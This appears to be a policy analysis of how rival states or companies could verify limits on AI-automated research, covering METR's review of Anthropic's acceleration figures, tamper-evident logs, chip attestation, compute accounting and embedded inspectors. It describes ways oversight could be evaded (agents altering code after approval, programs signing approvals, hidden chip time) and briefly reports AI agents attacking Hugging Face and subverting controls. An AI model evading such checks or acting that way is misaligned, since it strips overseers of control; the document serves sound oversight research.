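The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That may be because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models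 less to benchmarks than other developers do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that anyone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Including unreleased internal models made a lasting change more plausible. A rival that followed only product launches would have had weaker evidence of the change, and had it later.

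METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, which suggests that even a company with all its records open may be unable to provide the information an agreement on automation would require.

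Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is one of METR's most important findings for a rival but also one of the hardest to check.

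Anthropic also cancelled, before METR had reached a conclusion, a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. METR disclosed the cancellation and that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and turned it down. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

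### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements about its own acceleration with what the company had written privately. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. In its August report, Anthropic again concluded that the risk was low, and said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2".

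The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and said the company might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

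The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

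The wording of that threshold gives a rival reason for caution. A developer can meet it with a forecast that outsiders can't check, or stay under it by choosing a faster period as the baseline. An agreement would need to fix the baseline and define whether forecasts count.

### Which figure could an agreement limit?

A limit on the share of code written by AI would be easy to state but nearly useless at this stage. Anthropic is already above 90%, and going from 90% to 99% would raise the figure by only a tenth while cutting the human share from 10% to 1%. A company could also lower its AI share by having people retype or lightly edit what the model wrote.

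Limiting productivity would address people's worries more directly, but productivity is very hard to measure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average was about 12 times. METR treated these as very loose evidence.

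Researchers also disagree about how much such a gain speeds up AI progress. Cotra reasons that better models come from more compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. It also disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times what Anthropic observed. If staff really were 12 times faster in October, progress would be well short of double by Anthropic's conversion and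 well past double by Redwood's.

Limiting the rate of progress itself avoids that conversion, but the rate takes many months of data to estimate, and a company could exceed the limit through good ideas and successful hiring as well as through automation. The estimates are also highly uncertain. If the parties agreed to stay below twice the old pace and accepted an accusation only when the whole confidence interval lay above that limit, a developer could reach about 2.5 times the old pace, given METR's margin of error, before anyone could accuse it.

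Of these measures, the share of work that AI leads is the closest to human control. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so a 30% cap would have started to bind within months. But the share depends on which tasks are counted. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, adding 30 minor tasks led by people lowers the share to 20% without changing what the agents do. Each developer's model could also grade its own company too favorably, which is a reason to use the same outside grader for every developer.

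A ban on full autonomy would work better than a cap on the AI-led share. Anthropic reports no full autonomy, so it could accept the ban without giving anything up. Adding human-led tasks would not hide a breach, because a single fully autonomous project would break the rule. The obvious way to evade the ban is to give each project a nominal supervisor. A workable agreement might therefore ban full autonomy for a short list of important tasks and use the AI-led share as a warning sign. A party whose share passed 30% would have to admit inspectors or explain the increase, but would not automatically be in breach.

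### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report any case outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

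California's law does not require companies to report their level of automation. A company could truthfully report that it had assessed its internal use of AI and found the risk low, as Anthropic did in February and August, without saying how much of its research was led by AI. The summaries are confidential, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, so competitors learn little from either.

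New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet require any reports.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But the duties generally apply only once a developer places its model on the European market. A model used only by a company's own researchers may fall outside them, even if it does much of the work of developing the next product. Regulators would then learn about its role only when the successor went on sale, if at all.

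### Common metrics, and the case against publishing them

Anthropic wants developers to report figures on automation, oversight and compute. Researchers elsewhere have suggested also tracking how staff divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to equipment rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. Some of these would be quite easy to audit, because payrolls and computing bills are harder to reinterpret than a judgement about who led a project.

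Anthropic's first results show why companies that share a metric would also need to share an explanation of what it means. In August its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. That rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. The compute figures are also ambiguous. Safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could use a small share of its compute for safety while assigning many of its best people to it.

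Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing them for anyone who wants to slow the race. Knowing which part of model training a leader has automated, and what still limits its progress, could save a follower months of experiments. Even a number published without those details could do harm if a rival concluded from it that it was falling behind and should cut its own reviews.

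The objection is much stronger for the details than for the totals. A competitor who learns that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research learns almost nothing about how to copy it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but he thinks Congress should obtain the full version and backs a proposal to subpoena it.

A company selling shares may want its published figures to show investors how much its own AI can do, and to show regulators that it remains below a threshold. Letting an outside evaluator calculate the same measures at every company could reduce the temptation to slant the figures. METR's first report on frontier risks is a partial precedent. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and each received a private report. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR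 could publish but had no editorial control.

In an agreement, such an evaluator might tell the other parties only whether a developer was above or below the limit. That would protect most secrets, but if the limit were two, the other parties would get the same answer for a developer at 1.97 as for one at 1.1. Adding a second, lower threshold at perhaps 1.5 would give them some warning and reveal only a little more.

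## What could logs and chips prove about a rival's AI work?

A developer's published figures about itself are only as reliable as its records. An agreement could require developers to keep records that they cannot secretly rewrite, and to provide separate evidence from the chips that do the work. Together, the records and chip evidence could show fairly well how much computing a rival did and what kind, but much less about whether a person was in charge.

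### How a tamper-evident log works

An audit log is a record of actions and approvals that an outsider can check later. To make changes to it visible, engineers use a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. The log then works as follows:

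1. When an employee approves an agent's request, the system writes an entry and computes its digest.
2. The next entry includes that digest along with its own contents, and the system computes a digest of the whole.
3. Every later entry does the same, so the latest digest depends on everything before it.
4. At regular intervals the company sends the latest digest to an outsider.
5. To check the log, the outsider recomputes every digest from the start and compares the result with the one it holds.

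If the company alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the copy in the next entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a check that finds the first such break and shows whether an entry is missing or altered. The company could hide the change by recomputing all the later digests, but then the last one would differ from the outsider's copy. Without that copy, a fully rewritten log would look valid. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the method to robots, notes that the interval between digests sent to the outsider determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. A company that sent one digest a day would have up to a day to rewrite its recent records.

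A digest reveals nothing about the entries to the outsider, so the method protects secrets well. It is also mature. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's early work on time-stamping, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses a related structure across the whole internet.

However, the method cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore separates a log's integrity from its completeness, and tests completeness against a record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. An auditor compares the agent's log with a list of permissions on a separate server and the mail gateway's delivery record. For one email, an employee had clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server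 held no permission that covered the message. This exception refutes the claim under the firm's policy. The records can support the claim only if the gateway captured every email and each one matches a permission. If the server has lost an hour of records, the claim may remain undecided.

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the mail gateway is its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Inspectors could check that every large training run in the scheduler's records was approved beforehand. But the developer runs the scheduler, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that others must still trust any operator that keeps its own log, however well the log is sealed. A rival would therefore want at least one record that the developer could not write or suppress.

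### Sealed records of decisions to fire

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) designed such a record for weapons. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode. Instead, they wanted inspectors to be able to check, after a suspicious attack, whether a person had ordered it.

Under the proposal, the control console saves a short record each time an operator fires. The record contains what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The state keeps the record, while a "glass box", a device with a public design, stores the record's digest and the time. Inspectors collect the digests on regular visits. If somebody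 later alleges that a machine acted alone, the inspectors can ask the state for the record and check that it matches the digest.

A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires and receives the digest from the console. The order must come before the shot. A shot without a matching digest would suggest that the weapon had fired by itself, so the weapon's box provides a check on whether the console's records are complete, as Zhao's mail gateway does for the agent's log.

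Gubrud and Altmann say that leaked digests would reveal nothing useful, though the time stamps would still show when and how often an armed force had fired. A state could also use weapons it had never registered. Their proposal exempts some defences against incoming missiles because people react too slowly. They concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A video could show how long an officer took to give it, but not what she understood.

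### Chips that report what they ran

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which software it is running or what it has done. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in the chip. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software can then record each job, and the chip signs the record with its private key. An inspector confirms the signature with a matching public key. The signed record could establish that a model came from particular code and data, identified only by their digests.

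A developer might discard an inconvenient record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each chip could keep a permanent count of the records it has signed, so that a missing record would leave a gap.

Nvidia's recent chips already have versions of these features, along with Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program process encrypted data without exposing it to the machine's owner. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. But hardware used to verify an agreement between states would have to withstand an owner who physically holds the chip and may have the manufacturer's help. Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false statements with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020,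 and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A chip's location would be easier to prove than the work it does. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer unless another device has its signing key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using this method to enforce export controls, which would also test it before a wider agreement depended on it.

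Another approach puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart favour this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) because the small processor does not have to be fast, which makes it easier to secure, and because engineers could add it to existing chips.

### Power use and network traffic

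Inspectors could also classify a chip's work from outside by measuring the electricity it uses and the data it exchanges. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly send one another updates to the model. Inference, which means running a finished model, uses groups of dozens to a few hundred chips, and the groups need to exchange little more than text. Training and inference also differ in their power use. During inference, for example, a chip draws more power while it processes a prompt than while it writes the answer.

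These measurements reveal little about the developer's code, but they are fairly easy to fake. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference if it accepted running perhaps 20% slower. To make this harder, they suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while recording the power patterns of permitted jobs. The inspectors would then need to see code again only if the patterns changed.

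They are more hopeful about limiting the network itself. Chips could have fast connections within groups of, say, 128, but connections between groups would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras. The limit would hinder some permitted work with images and video, and it would fail if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

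*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns a more detailed measurement, the electric current flowing into each chip. Related recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers, the kind of cheating such sensors would have to detect.

Network taps would capture the data itself. Even at the level of a whole server, one tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to save only a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record traffic for later checks in a way both sides could trust. The gateway would supply raw evidence of computing, but inspectors would still have to work out whether the activity was permitted.

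Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would miss much of what matters for human control. An AI agent that designs experiments and a chatbot that answers customers are both doing inference, so the classifier would put automated research and customer service in the same category.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors could check what a job was by repeating parts of it. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, together with the code and data used between them. Inspectors would choose a checkpoint at random, repeat the declared steps that followed it, and see whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments between checkpoints, re-running 60 random segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one false one. For a run with 10,000 segments, this would take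 0.6% of the original computing.

The work would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted. Inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered the machines, and the developer would need to know that its model could not leave the building. One of the schemes from Harack and colleagues relies on a mutually verified data centre, combined with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

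A developer could try to fabricate a record that passes the test without doing the work. It could also join pieces of different runs, leaving errors only at a few joins, which a random sample would probably miss. Requiring developers to process training data in a verifiably random order makes fabrication harder, and running tests that need little compute on every segment could help find the joins. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. Random behaviour in the hardware can also make honest results differ slightly.

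Inspectors could also re-run agents' sessions to confirm which words came from the declared model. This would not show whether the remaining words, including "approved", came from a person or a simple program. It would also check only the work a developer has declared.

### Six layers and their readiness

Because each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines them into six layers. A complete layer would have to confirm that declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden group of chips existed. A cheat would target the weakest of these checks. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that defeating one would not defeat the rest.

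| Layer | What it would check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The owner or manufacturer may tamper with the chip |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Whether declared work is real and accounts for the chips' time | Wide margins of error |
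| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a breach | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | The rival's counter-intelligence |

The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but automation may weaken them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a serious breach. If AI agents did most of a developer's research, fewer people would be in a position to report one.

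Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce each mechanism. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means some innovation is needed.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
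|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Network limits between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns, with brief access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Location from response times | High | 2–4 years |
| Chip accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

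The two groups differ most over what states could do at short notice. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would probably be verifiable even if states needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for immature technology. MIRI, where both worked, said again in 2026 that inspections could begin almost immediately, though chip security remained inadequate. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the technical layers will probably be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. The views differ partly because this paper sets a stricter standard of secrecy, which rules out letting inspectors read a rival's code. Harack and colleagues, who hope for verifiable data-centre rules within a few years, agree that states could not verify them today.

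They also disagree about classification. Scher and Thiergart regard network limits as one of the best options for an early agreement, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats simple classification as a supplement, too coarse to complete any of the four checks. That paper covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, while Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may force inspectors to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips.

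The three reports are not independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, an author of the six-layer report, both also worked on the one by Harack and colleagues. All these periods begin when a serious effort starts, so waiting does not bring the technology closer.

### What 30,000 missing chips could do

Chip accounting combines these methods. Inspectors count a developer's chips, multiply by the hours in the period, and subtract the chip-hours they have matched to verified work. They then check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a breach.

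Suppose that inspectors cannot account for 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

This is just short of the 10^26 operations that Grok-3 passed in February 2025. If the largest runs have since quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's total computing power has, they now take about 10^27. The hidden run would be about a tenth of that and probably wouldn't produce the world's best model. But it would easily break a strict treaty, such as the draft that AI safety researchers published in November 2025. That draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, which the missing chips would reach in less than a day.

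The limit negotiators choose therefore determines how thorough the accounting must be. The last column below applies each limit to a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Limit, in operations | Time 30,000 chips would need | Chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of chips inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 23 hours | 320 | 99.98% |
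| 10^25 | 10 days | 3,200 | 99.8% |
| 10^26 | 96 days | 32,000 | 98.1% |
| 10^27 | 2.6 years | 320,000 | 81% |

A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement must also specify which types of chips to track. Its own analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

Counting chips may be easier than accounting for their time. A developer might run its declared jobs at 40% of maximum speed while persuading inspectors that 35% was the best it could do. That would free one-eighth of its chip time for secret work, equivalent to more than 200,000 of OpenAI's chips. If inspectors assumed a higher speed, an honest developer with less efficient software might appear to be hiding something. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips also often compute the same result twice to save memory, so a job that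 needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could falsely claim to have repeated work this way and use the extra operations for something else.

The missing chips could run unsupervised research agents instead of training models, and a limit on the size of training runs would not cover that use.

### What records of internal AI use could add

Chip evidence is most useful for a pacing agreement, because the amount of computing that goes into a model is a rough guide to its capability. It could also help enforce a waiting period. If inspectors could verify from the chips which model was running, they could see whether a new model had run on the company's research machines during a 14-day wait, but they might not be able to tell whether it was doing exempt safety research.

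To check an approval agreement, inspectors would need to link a chip's work to a person's decision. Zhao's main test for a valid approval is that it names the exact action and comes before it. To meet that test in AI development, a manager would sign an approval containing the digest of the training code and a limit on computing. The chips would include the digest of the code they ran in their signed record of the job. Inspectors could then match records to approvals and look for large jobs without an earlier approval. If an agent changed the code after the manager signed, the digests would differ. Secure chips could also refuse to start a job that had no approval.

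Records of internal AI use would cover the many actions too small to become a large job. For each agent session, a developer could log the model, the project, the person who started it, the permission setting, the amount of text produced and any approvals. These logs would be extremely sensitive, but the developer could keep them and give outsiders only the digests. Confidential computing might later allow an agreed program to search the logs and return a single answer, such as whether people had approved all the reserved decisions.

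Chip accounting would help check whether those logs are complete. If a developer's logs showed its agents producing eight trillion tokens, or pieces of words, on chips that should have produced ten trillion, the missing fifth might be due to idle time, inefficiency or unlogged agents. Inference speed varies so much that this comparison would reveal only large gaps.

If all of this worked, inspectors could confirm that a particular job was approved with the right key before it began, but not that the key's owner approved it. A manager who was tired of interruptions could let a program sign for her, and the chips would accept its signatures as valid. A physical key like the one Gubrud and Altmann proposed would make this more awkward, but she could leave it plugged in for the program to use.

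## What could inspectors inside AI companies find out?

Embedded evaluators are reviewers from another organisation who have continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outsiders this kind of access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. An evaluator working in the same office as a manager could notice that she had left her approval key plugged in, or ask her about the training run she had supposedly approved that morning.

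### Evaluators modelled on bank examiners

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. They would study the training process as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to the finished model is not enough. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, too early for any test of a final version to catch them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and testers can learn little about these from the model alone.

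Amodei uses banking as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners can demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice. An evaluator at an AI company has neither power and sees only what the company agrees to show.

Even with those powers, examiners can miss a great deal. In 2012 about 110 of them worked at JPMorgan Chase while its London traders built up positions that lost $6.2 billion. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information about the trades from its regulator.

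### What had begun by December 2026

A team from METR had started work inside Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and have much the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

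METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed came out three weeks later. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on them.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside teams on 16 November. One of them, the company Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The other three have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

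| Team | Size or length | What it can see | Limits on its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, continuing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training records, approved employees | Redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
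| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Redactions; nothing on unreleased models |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring records | Redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no team could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the teams.

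The teams at OpenAI are studying how models behave and whether safeguards catch misbehavior. None of their published assignments covers how much of the research is led by AI or how carefully people review it, so the teams may learn little about human control even where they have good access.

Google and Meta have done less. Both let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the exercise lasted only a month.

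### Whole-lab inspection

Governments could ask for much more. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's frontier companies, an arrangement called whole-lab inspection. Both authors work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

The inspectors would be able to read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They would also work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. With that access, the authors argue, inspectors could enforce several limits on automated research:

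- They could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any of them is research into more capable models.
- They could cap how long an agent may work without a person.
- They could track how much compute the company spends on running its own agents.
- They could stop AI systems from launching training runs or authorising deployments.

Inspectors could also restrict post-training, the stage that teaches a model particular skills, by measuring how much it improves the model and checking what the training data covers. They might leave safety training unrestricted but stop training in other skills.

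Choussat and Khoja think inspections need no new technology because the companies already collect the evidence. They write that most of the companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that all keep logs of experiments. An inspector would need an account with the right permissions. Secure chips and sealed sensors are necessary only if the two governments insist on proving compliance while keeping the work secret. Otherwise, people can do the checking.

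This approach would also help inspectors tell exempt safety research from forbidden work during a waiting period, a difference that may not be clear from chip records. An inspector who has read a project's messages for months would usually know what the work is for. But staff might write less down if they know a rival government reads their messages, which is one reason to have inspectors there in person.

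### Secrets, hidden sites and withdrawn access

Inspections would reveal each side's methods to the other, but Choussat and Khoja argue that each side would learn most of them anyway. Researchers change employers, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company Slack, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. If one country tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore soon be using the same ideas.

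That reply overstates how completely secrets leak. If they leaked that completely, Anthropic would have had little reason to redact METR's evidence. A stolen idea may also take months to arrive and lack the details that make it work, whereas an inspector could read the code the same day. The leader would lose the most from inspections, so the United States would give up more than China. Inspectors would also learn exactly how close each company was to its next advance, which could make the race more dangerous.

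Inspectors' own systems would become targets too. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. Two months later attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

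Inspectors also cannot watch a laboratory they don't know about. To find hidden ones, Choussat and Khoja propose that the main chip makers hand over their production and sales records, so that the totals can be compared with the chips at declared sites. They would also use satellite images and electricity data to look for unexplained data centres. Like any other scheme, this depends on accounting for chips, and smuggled chips make that harder. Inspectors inside companies could also help, because a secret project needs skilled people, and an inspector who knows the staff can ask why several good engineers have stopped coming to meetings.

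A host could also withdraw inspectors' access. Choussat and Khoja reply that the other side could slow the host down by force, through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Export controls are a believable threat. Sabotage could start the conflict that the agreement was supposed to prevent, and a government might hesitate to order it over a cancelled inspection. But expelling inspectors is visible, so the other parties could drop their own limits the same day.

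A company is more likely to reduce its evaluators' access gradually than to remove them. Transluce has limited protection against this because it can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Amodei has since proposed legislation covering embedded evaluators, which could take decisions about access away from the company.

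### Who would do the inspecting?

Evaluators who need a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who enters the building. According to a press report described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, but Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic and helps its own clients use Claude.

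Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. Banks in the United States fund their own supervision through fees to one of their main regulators, but a bank cannot pick a friendlier examiner. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund while someone else assigned the evaluators.

Publishing the evidence is another safeguard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators explain what they looked at and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell tough evaluators from overly friendly ones. Redactions weaken this check where an evaluator's judgement matters most.

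There may also be too few people who can do the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to each system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Assigning six inspectors to each of eleven developers would take 66 people, which seems possible. Assigning each developer as many inspectors as JPMorgan has would take about 1,200, and the companies could outbid any inspectorate for most of them. An agreement could begin with the five developers that have the most compute and a short list of reserved decisions, which would need far fewer inspectors than monitoring everything.

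Reading the records is harder than finding the staff. Six inspectors who each spent five minutes on a transcript and worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 144,000 transcripts a year between them. At that rate, they would need more than 3,000 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for its security review.

Choussat and Khoja propose that AI agents read the records first and pass suspicious ones to people. The agents could come from the company or from outside. Using the company's own is risky because the model looking for forbidden research may be the same one that helps with it. Outside models also make mistakes. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a leading model missed 19% of known violations. That error rate matters much more when looking for a single decision that an agent should have left to a person than when looking for a project that runs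 for months. Such a project leaves thousands of transcripts, and a model that misses a fifth of them still finds plenty.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can tell inspectors which records to read. Inspectors can also interview members of a team separately and compare their accounts. For example, if four people each name a different manager as the one who approved a training run, the run may not have been approved at all.

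Whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing unprompted, are most useful when many people know about a breach. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The first row below sets n to 287, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. The second row is for a hypothetical project in which AI does most of the work.

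| People who know | Chance of a report if q is 1% | Chance of a report if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Real colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their choices aren't independent. The table still shows why a state or company that frightens its staff can keep a large secret, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

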